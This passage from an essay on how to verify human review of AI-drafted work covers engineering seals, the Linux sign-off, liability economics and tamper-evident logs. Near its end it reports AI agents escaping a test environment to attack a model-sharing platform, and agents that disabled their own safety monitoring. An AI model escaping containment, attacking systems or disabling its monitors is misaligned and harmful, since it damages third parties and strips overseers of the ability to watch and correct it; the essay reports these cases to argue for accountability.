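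Florida also has a rule for an engineer who adopts plans that another engineer has already sealed. She does not have to redraw them, but she must be able to produce evidence that she recreated all the work behind them, including calculations, site visits and research. The rule looks like a promising model for engineers who take over AI drafts, but calculations are now weaker evidence than they were when it was written. A complete set of fresh calculations was then good evidence that somebody had done them, whereas an AI system can now produce one in minutes. Evidence of a site visit may therefore be the most convincing sign that the engineer did the work herself.

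### The Linux sign-off

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, use a much narrower signature. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with her name to certify that she wrote the code and may submit it under the project's licence, or that she received it from a source that allows her to pass it on. The developers introduced the practice in 2004, after a company called SCO claimed that Linux contained its code.

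The sign-off is a line of text that anyone could type, but Git, which stores the kernel's history, keeps it with a hash that covers the exact code. Maintainers who pass the code on add their own sign-offs, so an investigator can trace who vouched for a change and in what order they handled it.

Signing off does not certify that the code works. A reviewer can add a separate "Reviewed-by" line to state that she carried out a technical review and believes the change is sound, without guaranteeing it. Her claim to have examined the code is no easier to prove than the engineer's, but it is explicit, so nobody has to infer it from a signature about something else.

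The Linux kernel's current guidance forbids AI tools from adding a sign-off, because only a human can legally certify the code's origin. The human contributor must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The guidance also asks her to name the tool in an "Assisted-by" line. That line has the usual problems of contribution-based disclosure, but she is responsible for the code she signed even if she leaves the line out.

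AI weakens one part of the certificate. A programmer who wrote a function herself usually knows where it came from. If a model wrote it, she may have no way of knowing whether it closely resembles somebody else's copyrighted code. She could sign in good faith and still be wrong about the code's origin, which is the main thing the signature is supposed to establish.

### Which criteria survive self-reporting

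In the table, a criterion survives self-reporting if somebody who would gain by lying cannot easily produce the record that proves it.

| Criterion | Fact it depends on | Record that would prove it | Survives self-reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people confirm a biometric match | Two qualified people each verified it separately | Two secure log entries, with the first answer hidden from the second person | The two approvals do; the examination does not |
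| Human review of published text | Somebody examined the substance | None; corrections and fact-check notes help | No |
| Editorial responsibility | A person or organisation is legally responsible | Public notice and company records | Yes |
| Meaningful human involvement (UK) | A person really took part in the decision | None for one decision; patterns across many help | Only with a good audit |
| Human involvement (California) | The reviewer had knowledge and authority, and analysed the case | Test results and a written delegation, but nothing for the analysis | Knowledge and authority do; analysis does not |
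| Clinician read the patient message | She read and reviewed it | None; an approval shows only that she clicked | No |
| No AI used in a court filing | Nobody used AI to prepare it | None | No |
| Cited cases exist | The cases are real | Legal databases | Yes |
| Engineer in responsible charge | She controlled and supervised the work | Project files and prompt questioning | Partly |
| Linux sign-off | The contributor may submit the code | The kernel's history proves who signed, not where the code came from | The signature does; the code's origin does not |

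The criteria that can be verified after the event concern people's formal positions, the order of events, or facts that anyone can look up. Most of the others concern reading and thinking.

### Two clauses rewritten

California's exemption for patient messages depends on whether a clinician "read and reviewed" the text. A verifiable version might be:

*A clinic may omit the disclaimer only if a licensed or certified provider, using credentials issued to her alone, approved the exact text before the clinic sent it; the message gives her name and licence number; and the clinic can produce the record of her approval on request.*

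The patient can look up the licence and ask the named clinician about the message. An inspector can compare the message with the approved version. The clause no longer includes a promise that anyone read the message, and a clinician could still approve it in a second. But the clinic no longer benefits from making a claim that nobody can check, and the clinician has a reason to read the message because it goes out under her name.

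The British test of "meaningful human involvement" needs a larger change, because a name alone would defeat its purpose. One possibility is to look at the order of events:

*A person is meaningfully involved in a decision only if she had the power to decide either way without anyone's permission, had access to the full file, and recorded her own decision before the system showed her its recommendation.*

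Software can record all of this except whether the officer was free in practice to decide. Suppose the system recommends refusing 20 of 100 loans. An officer who enters "accept" every time to save effort will disagree with all 20 recommended refusals. If she then switches to "refuse" all 20 times, an auditor will notice, because a careful officer would have refused at least some of those loans from the start.

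But she has to study every file unaided, which loses most of the time the system was supposed to save. The lender could instead show her only the 20 recommended refusals mixed with 20 other files, without telling her which are which, and use the safeguards for automated decisions in the remaining cases. The new clause would also exclude some genuine involvement. An officer who reads the recommendation first, spends an hour on the file and then overturns the recommendation has surely been involved, but she would fail this test.

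### Approvals faster than anyone can read

The best-known example of nominal review comes from American health insurance. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* recounts that the insurer Cigna reportedly used a system called PXDX that let its doctors deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, which broke the story in 2023, reported more than 300,000 denials over two months, which would have taken the doctors about 100 hours in total at that rate. Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the reviews took place after patients had received treatment.

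If the reporting was accurate, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim means the doctors cannot have examined more than a tiny fraction of the claims they signed. It does not prove that nobody ever opened a file, because a doctor who spent ten minutes on one claim in 500 and no time on the rest would have the same average.

The same arithmetic works for engineers. If a careful check takes two hours, an engineer can make four in an eight-hour day. If her firm's AI system drafts 40 calculations and she signs them all that day, at least 36 went out without a careful check. Once experts agreed on how long a check takes, a regulator could prove this neglect from the number of signatures alone, even though no single record would reveal it and nobody could say which 36 were affected. But signing only four calculations a day would not prove that she had checked those four.

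In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that this situation is becoming normal in software development, where AI agents write changes to a program, automated tests check them, and a person approves each one. They compare the rate at which decisions arrive with the rate at which a person can properly examine them. While decisions arrive no faster than the reviewer can examine them, she can understand what she approves. Adding more agents can keep increasing the rate of decisions, but human time and attention limit the rate of review. Once decisions outpace review by enough, she still has the authority to approve changes but can no longer understand them. They call this a responsibility vacuum, because nobody has both the authority to make a decision and the capacity to understand it.

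Romanchuk and Bondar think the usual remedy, adding automated tests, makes the vacuum worse. Test results take less time to read than the code, so a busy reviewer relies on them and loses the habit of reading the code. The record of her approval looks the same whether she read the code or only the test results.

They offer no data and say the argument needs none. Their basic point about capacity is hard to dispute, and the engineer's 40 signatures illustrate it. But they also claim that beyond some threshold, examination stops serving as a basis for decisions altogether, which does not follow. The engineer could check the four riskiest calculations properly and leave the other 36 to automated tests. The argument also concerns understanding, not safety. A change that passes excellent tests may be safer than one a tired person has read, but by their definition it still creates a vacuum if nobody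 understands it.

An ordinary sign-off would not let her show which four she had checked. A firm could offer two kinds of approval, "examined" and "released on automated tests", much as Linux developers separate signing off from reviewing. Engineers would use the second honestly only if it had few consequences for them. If the firm punished them for it, they would soon report 40 examinations a day, though the firm could at least tell from the arithmetic that this was implausible.

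Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for an organisation. It can slow the system down to the speed of its reviewers, make somebody responsible for whole batches or systems, or let the system act on its own authority and treat the results as the organisation's liability. If it chooses either of the last two, it gives up the idea that a signature on each output means somebody understood that output.

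### The case for "meaningful"

Lawyers can reasonably reply that courts have always judged private facts, such as whether a killer intended to kill, from indirect evidence, and that they can judge whether a review was meaningful in the same way.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over alleged fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had made the decisions and that two specialists had to agree on each. Their agreement would have satisfied a rule that required only signatures, but the court was not persuaded that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers personally before deciding, and it had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its staff had.

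Several weak signs can together make a strong case. Suppose a court thinks a loan officer's reviews are equally likely to have been real or nominal. It then learns that she spent under a minute on each file, never overturned the system in 500 cases, and rarely opened the supporting documents. If each fact is four times as common among nominal reviewers as among real ones, and the facts are independent, together they favour nominal review by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. The probability that her reviews were nominal rises from 50% to about 98%.

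The probability depends heavily on the three facts being independent. The lender may have sent her only the easiest cases, which would explain all three. The second and third facts would then add almost nothing to the first, and the probability would be closer to 80%. A court can take that explanation into account, whereas a fixed rule that condemned anyone who took less than a minute would leave no room for it.

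An open standard is also harder to game. If a rule defined meaningful review as spending 60 seconds on the file, many reviewers would soon spend barely more than that. A reviewer who doesn't know which facts a court will consider has to worry about all of them, so she may find it easier to read the files than to fake a review.

But an open standard takes more work to apply. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a legislator does the work of writing a precise rule once, while people have to interpret a vague standard each time they apply it. Precise rules are therefore more efficient for conduct that occurs often and in similar forms. An office that signs off 500 loans a day needs to know beforehand what to record, and cannot wait for a judge to decide what "meaningful" meant in each case. For a loan that ends in court, a careful look at all the evidence may be well worth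 the effort.

The burden of proof also matters. The drivers could not have shown what Uber's staff had been thinking, but in the court's view Uber had to show that its human involvement was real. If the drivers had carried the whole burden, the same gaps in the evidence would have counted against them.

Even with the burden of proof on the deployer, a long series of decisions provides much better evidence than a single one. The loan officer's 500 unchanged recommendations are informative, but the engineer may have signed only one calculation for the building whose beam failed. If the file was open for a reasonable time and she can now explain the calculation, a court deciding whether her review was "meaningful" may have little evidence beyond her signature.

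## Liability that follows the signer and the harm

If the engineer were liable simply because she signed the calculation and the beam failed, a court would need no evidence about her review. Under this rule, called strict liability, a person pays for the harm she causes, however careful she was. Under negligence, she pays only if she took less care than she should have. Engineers and most other professionals are generally liable only for negligence, so making signers strictly liable would change the law.

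The building's owner would still have to prove who signed, what the failure cost him, and that the calculation, not poor steel or a builder's mistake, caused it. These facts can all be verified. If the rule made the deployer liable instead, the owner would have to show which firm used the system, which he could usually do from the firm's contracts and invoices.

### What a court must know

The best-known test for negligence comes from Learned Hand, an American judge who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Under his formula, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. On the earlier figures, a €200 check prevents €2,000 of expected harm, so skipping it is clearly negligent.

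To apply the formula, the court has to know what a check costs, how much harm it prevents, and whether the engineer made one. Experts can estimate the cost and the harm prevented from calculations in general, but only the engineer knows whether the check was made.

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Either can lead people to take the right amount of care if courts are well informed. Under strict liability, an engineer checks because she loses €700 on average if she does (€200 for the check and €500 in damages) and €2,500 if she doesn't. Under negligence with perfect evidence, she also checks, because a careful engineer pays no damages and her only cost is the €200 check.

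The rules differ in who bears the remaining €500, and Shavell showed that this affects how often people do the risky thing at all. Suppose the engineer could do the calculation by hand, without errors, for €400 more than the AI draft costs. Working by hand would be better, because the AI draft needs a €200 check and still causes €500 of harm. She will work by hand under strict liability, but under negligence she will use the AI draft because the owner bears the €500.

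Negligence also works less well when the court cannot tell whether an engineer checked. Suppose it finds against half of all engineers whose beams fail, careful or not. Skipping the check then costs an engineer €1,250 on average and making it costs €450, so she still checks. But the court has in effect applied strict liability at half the damages and chosen at random which engineers pay. If the owner has to prove carelessness and never can, the engineer pays no damages whether or not she checks, so she has no financial reason to check.

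### The damages that make her check

Let *p* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *q* the share of errors a check catches, *c* the cost of a check, and *D* the damages she pays if the beam fails. If she skips the check, she expects to pay *pD*. If she makes it, she spends *c* and expects to pay *p*(1 − *q*)*D* for the errors she misses. Checking is at least as cheap for her if

*D* ≥ *c*/(*pq*).

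With *c* at €200 and *q* at 80%, the damages she must face rise quickly as the AI system improves.

| Drafts with an error | Damages needed | Harm a check prevents | Checks if she pays the full €50,000? | Checks if she can pay only €20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €5,000 | €2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | €12,500 | €800 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.25% | €20,000 | €500 | Yes | Only just |
| 1% | €25,000 | €400 | Yes | No |
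| 0.5% | €50,000 | €200 | Only just | No |
| 0.1% | €250,000 | €40 | No | No |

An engineer who pays for the whole loss will check a draft when the check costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. At an error rate of 0.1% she will stop checking, because she would be spending €200 to prevent €40 of expected harm. A law that required a human to review every draft would make her continue until the law was amended. Under strict liability, the government doesn't need to know the error rate, because the engineer has a strong incentive to find it out herself.

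### People who cannot pay and harm nobody traces

In the last column of the table, the engineer owns only €20,000. A judgment for €50,000 costs her no more than one for €20,000, so she checks only if at least 1.25% of drafts contain an error. At error rates between 0.5% and 1.25%, checks are worth making but she does not make them. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. It gets worse as the harm grows. If the beam could kill somebody and the loss were €5 million, checks would be worth making down to an error rate of 0.005%, but she would still stop at 1.25%.

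Negligence works slightly better here, provided the court can tell who checked. A check then frees her from all liability, even for errors she misses, so she keeps checking as long as *p* is at least 1%, the point at which *p* times €20,000 equals the €200 cost of a check.

Some harm never leads to a claim. The beam may sag without anyone measuring it, the owner may blame the builder, or the engineer may have retired abroad by the time the ceiling cracks. If *t* is the chance that somebody traces the harm to her and makes her pay, the condition becomes *D* ≥ *c*/(*pqt*). If only half of failures lead to payment, the required damages double, to €10,000 at an error rate of 5% and €100,000 at 0.5%. An engineer who pays €50,000 each time she is held liable will stop checking once the error rate drops below 1%. One who can pay only €20,000 will stop once it drops below 2.5%.

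Courts could in principle make up for this by doubling the damages, but doubling them would have no effect on an engineer who could not pay the original amount.

A more promising answer is to make her firm liable as well. A firm with €1 million can pay for the beam, so it wants every worthwhile check to be made. It still faces the original problem of getting the engineer to make them, but her supervisor, unlike a court, can act on what her colleagues have seen. Deployer liability therefore makes use of some knowledge that nobody could prove in court. Legislators can also require signers to carry insurance, which guarantees payment but may weaken their incentive to check.

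### Vigilance costs more as AI improves

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found a similar problem in what firms pay for oversight. According to a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI system gets more reliable, because people spend their effort on output that is almost always correct. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A sensible manager may therefore put off adopting a better system, accept occasional failures with no human oversight, or even prefer a worse system that keeps people alert.

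Suppose, for example, that the engineer's firm pays her a bonus for each correct calculation instead of charging her for each failure. The bonus must also be at least *c*/(*pq*), which is €5,000 at an error rate of 5% and €50,000 at 0.5%, but the firm would pay it on nearly every calculation.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) showed in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that cleverer bonuses do not solve this. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and the worker is risk-neutral, the average payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Payments under other accuracy-based schemes might grow more slowly, but they still grow without limit as *p* approaches zero in every scheme the paper considered, including random spot checks and comparisons between workers. Their remedy is to plant known errors, so that the reward for vigilance no longer depends on how often the AI system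 fails by itself.

Their proofs assume that a worker's pay for a task can never fall below zero, but under liability it can. If damages are set at the minimum, *c*/(*pq*), an engineer who always checks pays *c*(1 − *q*)/*q* on average, which is €50 whatever the error rate. At a 5% error rate she has one chance in 100 of losing €5,000, and at 0.5% she has one chance in 1,000 of losing €50,000. So the average cost of keeping her vigilant need not rise as AI improves, but the rare loss grows until it is more than she owns.

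Real people may not fully follow these calculations. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people tend to accept AI recommendations when they aren't rewarded for verifying them. Bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgment was likely to add the most improved the results, but people also completed fewer tasks.

### The operator or the developer

The engineer can catch the AI system's errors, but only the developer can make it produce fewer of them. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines which of the two should pay when both could have reduced the harm.

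In the model, an expert chooses between a safe course, such as a proven design, and a risky one, such as an innovative design that may hurt someone. An AI system advises her, but its advice may rest on false information. She can pay to check it, though checking exposes only some false advice. Beforehand, the developer decides how much to invest in the system's accuracy, and the expert cannot see that decision.

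If the expert operating the system is liable, she bears all the harm, so she checks and chooses optimally given the system's accuracy. But the developer invests nothing in improving the system beyond the existing state of the technology, because buyers would not notice an improvement or pay for it, and the developer is not liable for errors.

Developer liability brings about the investment but distorts what the expert does. She might be expected to become reckless, since somebody else pays, but De Chiara and colleagues found that she may also become too timid. If she cares about her reputation and knows that she won't bother to check the AI system's advice when she isn't liable, she may avoid both the system and the risky design.

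Weighing the two effects for high-risk activities, they concluded that operator liability can be better only if it leads the operator to make checks that are worth their cost. Once the underlying technology is accurate enough, developer liability is always better. With the numbers behind one of their charts, their formulas put that point at about 65% of the advice resting on sound information, although a liable operator would keep checking until about 89%. Those numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, but they show that a society might rationally give up some useful checking to get a better system.

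The conclusion holds only if buyers cannot see how accurate a system is. If they can, the developer can charge more for a better one, and operator liability gives both sides the right incentives. Reliable public error rates would therefore strengthen the case for making the signer pay.

De Chiara and colleagues also considered a compromise in which the operator is liable unless she checked, and the developer pays if she did. This can lead operators to make wasteful checks just to escape liability. They would also have to prove that they checked, and sometimes what they found, and the researchers warn that the litigation could be unreasonably expensive. Liability would again depend on the claim "I checked", which the engineer could hardly ever prove. All these results also assume that both sides can pay for the harm in full.

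### Pledges, penalty clauses and insurance

A signer can also accept liability voluntarily, and her willingness to do so may indicate how skilled she is. Suppose one engineer still catches 80% of errors, while another has relied on AI drafts for years and now catches only 20%. Clients cannot tell from their work which is which. A promise to pay €50,000 if the beam fails costs the first engineer €500 on average and the second €2,000. If clients will pay €1,000 extra for a calculation with that promise, only the first engineer gains by making it. Clients can therefore learn about an engineer's skill, which no one can verify, from her willingness to sign a contract that depends only on whether the beam fails, which is verifiable.

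Andreas Bauer has written a series of theoretical papers on such pledges. He discloses that he founded and runs a compliance and strategy firm, and such firms help clients with some of the measures he discusses. He chose the figures in the papers to fit published evidence and did not estimate them from data on pledges.

*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) examines when the pledge can work under the law. If a client can prove only half of the failures, the pledge has to be twice his loss to compensate him on average. But English and American courts refuse to enforce clauses that they regard as penalties. Bauer's central assumption is that American courts will enforce at most the client's loss, and English courts about three times the loss. Where the law rules out a larger pledge, the provider has to make failures easier to prove, for instance with logs and audit trails. That conclusion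 suits a compliance firm, but it also follows from the arithmetic, because the same expected payment can be reached by raising either the share of failures that can be proved (*t*) or the pledge (*D*).

The limit on penalties may change. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, English courts have asked whether a clause is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, supposes that judges came to accept the preservation of human skill as such an interest. Clients would pay for that skill only if they could rely on large pledges, and judges would see an interest worth protecting only if clients paid for it. The market could therefore settle into either of two stable states, one with large enforceable pledges and one with ordinary compensation only. If insurers withdrew for long enough, it could shift to the second and stay there even after they returned.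 This remains a thought experiment, because Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest.

Insurance matters because few engineers could honour a €50,000 pledge themselves. Suppose an insurer covers the whole pledge and charges each of the two engineers €1,250 because it can't tell which is more skilled. The pledge now costs both the same, so the client can't use it to tell them apart either. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) proves more generally that insurance widens the range of jobs for which a pledge can separate skilled providers from unskilled ones only if the insurer inspects how the provider keeps its staff's skills in practice. Since January 2026, some general liability policies have excluded generative AI altogether.

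The same insurance would weaken the engineer's reason to check. A deductible can preserve that reason only if it is at least *c*/(*pq*). At an error rate of 5%, she could insure everything above €5,000. At 1% she would have to bear the first €25,000 of any loss, and at 0.5% the whole loss. As AI improves, insurers will therefore have to rely less on deductibles and more on finding out what the people they insure do.

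### What claimants have to prove

European Union law will soon make developers liable for harm without proof of carelessness. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so a company that develops an AI system is a manufacturer, though free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

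Suppose the beam is in a family's house, and the family sues the developer of the drafting system. The engineer's conduct does not reduce what the developer owes them, because the directive forbids any reduction on the ground that a third party's act or omission also contributed. The family can be paid before anyone works out how much of the failure was due to the system and how much to the engineer. That can be settled later, if the developer seeks a contribution from her under national law.

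The hard part for the family is showing that the system was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts could reasonably disagree about how much safety that means for a system sold with a warning that an engineer must check every draft. The answer will depend on the system's presentation and foreseeable use, among other things.

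Two provisions help claimants who lack evidence. Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose it. This resembles the inference from Simons's missing licence. But the duty covers only evidence that the developer has, so the court still needs some idea of what exists. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity. The developer may rebut either presumption.

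A developer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Outsiders can examine that claim because it depends on published research and industry practice, not on how hard the developer's staff tried.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the owner of an office block cannot use it to claim for damage to the building. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The directive also does not make the engineer liable for her signature, because she supplied a service and did not manufacture the software. Claims against her depend on national law and usually require proof of fault.

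A second European law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, was meant to help with those claims. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove, by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume some of what claimants could not prove. As Bauer notes, the European Commission withdrew it from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and has proposed no successor. European claimants therefore get less help when they must prove that the defendant was careless than when liability does not depend on care.

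In California, since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Whether a company developed or used a system is usually easy to prove. But the law does not impose strict liability. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault, and a claimant suing for negligence still has to prove negligence.

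On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In July, agents running on the company's experimental models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days. Nobody had told the agents to attack, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight.

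The suit rests on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI's public statements about its safety practices are on record, and logs should show what the agents did. It is much harder to establish what the company knew beforehand, and the company holds most of the evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators after disclosing 27 publicly. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the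 problem, and that every major AI lab faces it.

The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But a court could count violations differently, and the state is also seeking restitution, the surrender of profits, and orders to change how the company works.

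In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would go further. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On that description, a claimant would have to show whose model it was, what it did and whom it harmed. A developer could hardly escape liability by claiming that it intended the harm, so the word "unintended" should not make cases depend on the developer's private intentions. The final wording might well add a test of reasonable care.

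### Errors the signer could not have caught

The strict rule makes the engineer pay for errors that she looked for and missed. Even a careful check misses one error in five, which costs her an average of €500 per calculation. She can add that sum to her fee, and a client who pays it is better off than one who bears an uninsured loss of €50,000. But this answer assumes that a check catches most errors.

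In some work, checking catches almost no errors. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a system that finds tumours from pixel patterns no doctor can see. The doctor cannot verify the result with her own senses, so the burden of the precaution "effectively approaches infinity". In the formula for damages, as *q* approaches zero, so does the effect of any sum she might have to pay. She might refuse to use the system, which could be useful if the system is bad. If she does use it, her liability only insures the patient against the developer's mistakes.

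Htin would keep liability based on negligence, but would presume that a developer was negligent if its system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Htin argues that strict liability would burden innovation and fit badly with systems that change after release. The concern about innovation has some force, though the harm is a cost of the innovation whoever pays for it. Htin's own account of the courts also weakens the case for negligence. When nobody can say what a reasonable overseer should have done, judges tend to infer from the accident that she did too little, so a careful signer may still have to pay after an expensive trial.

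A better exception would depend on how hard the error was to detect. After a beam fails, the court could mix the original draft with sound ones and ask ten qualified engineers to check them all. If nearly all the engineers missed the error, the signer would not be liable. The court would need no evidence about what the signer did, and hindsight could not bias the engineers because they would not know which beam had failed.

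Suppose any careful engineer would catch four errors in five, and nobody would catch the fifth. If the signer is liable only for errors a careful engineer would catch, skipping the check costs her €2,000 on average, while checking costs €200. She gains €1,800 by checking, the same as under full strict liability, but a careful engineer no longer pays any damages. If each of the ten panel members spends €200 on the failed draft, and one calculation in 100 fails, the panel adds €20 per calculation, plus the cost of checking the sound drafts.

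In practice, some engineers will catch an error that others miss. If eight of the ten catch it, a careful signer may still have missed it, and she will have to pay. The exception would also leave the owner with the loss from errors that nobody could catch, unless the developer is liable for those. With both rules in place, the owner could recover his loss from the engineer or the developer without anyone having to prove whether the engineer read the draft.

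## Records and planted errors that show whether review took place

A liability rule can leave open whether the engineer read the draft, but her firm, its insurer and a regulator may still want to know. Once a beam has failed, it is usually too late to find out. A rule can avoid this problem by requiring somebody to create the evidence during the work. Car regulators already require similar evidence of whether the driver or the automated system was in control.

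### Recorders in automated cars

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake while the driver stays ready to take over. The version in force since January 2023 requires every car with such a system to have a recorder. The recorder stores each request for the driver to take over, and each time the system switches on or off, with the reason, such as the driver pressing the off switch or overriding the system by steering or braking. Every entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second, and an investigator must be able to tell which software version was running.

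Suppose a car crashes at 14:03:20. The driver says the car was driving itself, and the manufacturer says she had taken over. If the recorder logged a request for her to take over at 14:03:08 and no deactivation, the system was still in control. If she grabbed the wheel half a second before the impact, the override and the collision may have the same timestamp, so the regulation requires the record to show which came first. Investigators can use these records to determine who was in control without estimating how much of the driving she did.

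The data must survive a crash and remain readable if the car loses its main power supply, and the manufacturer must protect it against tampering. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulations, the responsible UN working party agreed that the data could be used to decide liability, but that this was not its main purpose. The recorder does not settle who was at fault. For example, a driver may have taken control two seconds before the crash because the system was steering her into a barrier.

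Delegates are still revising the regulation. One May 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would replace the word "override" with "deactivate". Separate guidance on automated driving systems in general, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let people see on the car's display when the system was switched on and off. Drivers would then not have to rely on the manufacturer for evidence that might count against the company.

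### The 30-second rule

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the system counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. It also counts as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on and the car refused. A company therefore cannot omit a crash from its reports on the grounds that the system handed back control two seconds before the impact.

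A car at 100 km/h travels more than 800 metres in 30 seconds, so the rule also covers some crashes in which the driver had switched the system off and then made her own mistake. This does little harm in a reporting rule, because a report only gives NHTSA a reason to look into the crash. Using the same 30-second test to make the manufacturer pay would be unfair.

The order covers only some of the crashes within the 30 seconds. Companies have five days to report a crash in which somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and file monthly reports of some crashes that only damaged property.

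In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA said it would keep the order in its current form and was planning to turn it into a regulation. It said it had defined "crash" broadly and objectively to limit the judgment calls companies have to make. They need only decide whether a vehicle hit something and whether damage or injury occurred or was alleged.

Companies can report only the crashes they hear about. The order covers crashes they learn of from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, but a manufacturer whose cars send back little data will probably learn of fewer crashes. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticised NHTSA for missing a chance to address underreporting. It also objected that towing alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable.

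### What a log of AI output can prove

Recorders work well in cars because every command to the steering or brakes passes through the car. Writing doesn't have to pass through a single system, since an author can retype a chatbot's answer from another screen.

A firm can still control how it releases finished work. If builders accept only calculations released through the firm's software, the software can record which AI system produced the draft, when the engineer opened it, what she changed and which version she approved. A rule modelled on the 30-second rule could treat a calculation as AI-assisted if an AI system supplied any part of the file during the project, so nobody would need to work out what share of the final version was the engineer's.

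The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These duties apply from the same postponed dates as the duty of human oversight in Article 14.

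Many kinds of harm can take more than six months to appear. The engineer's beam failed a year after she signed, so if her firm had followed the same six-month minimum, it could have deleted the log months before anybody asked for it. A rule that relies on logs should require firms to keep them for as long as people can bring claims.

Even a complete log shows only what happened on the screen. If the engineer had a forty-page file open for two hours and scrolled to the last page, she could have examined it, but she may have spent the time on the phone. Tracking her eyes with a camera would intrude considerably on her privacy and still not show whether she understood what she was looking at.

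### Who keeps the log

A log is weak evidence if those it concerns can alter it. Suppose the engineer's firm discovers after the beam fails that she signed the calculation ten seconds after opening it. The firm may be liable too, and it controls the server. It could change the opening time from 16:41 to 14:41 to make the review appear to have taken two hours.

Hashes can make such changes detectable. The software includes in each log entry the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes the opening time, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next. The firm could hide this by recomputing every later entry, so each evening it also sends the latest hash to its insurer or another outsider. If the firm rewrites the log a year later, it will not match the hashes the outsider holds. This takes very little effort, and the outsider learns nothing about the calculations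 because a hash does not reveal the file's contents.

The outsider can prove only that the log has not changed since the firm sent the hash. The firm might still have entered a false time or switched off logging for an afternoon. Numbering the entries and having an independent server supply the times would make both harder. Sending the outsider each entry as it occurs would be safer still, but would reveal more private information than sending hashes.

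AI systems should not control their own logs either. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

### Outside auditors

Someone independent also has to examine the records. Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

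It will be easy to verify on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors may inspect and who chooses and pays them. Companies must hire auditors before the standards are due, so the first auditors may begin with no common standard to apply.

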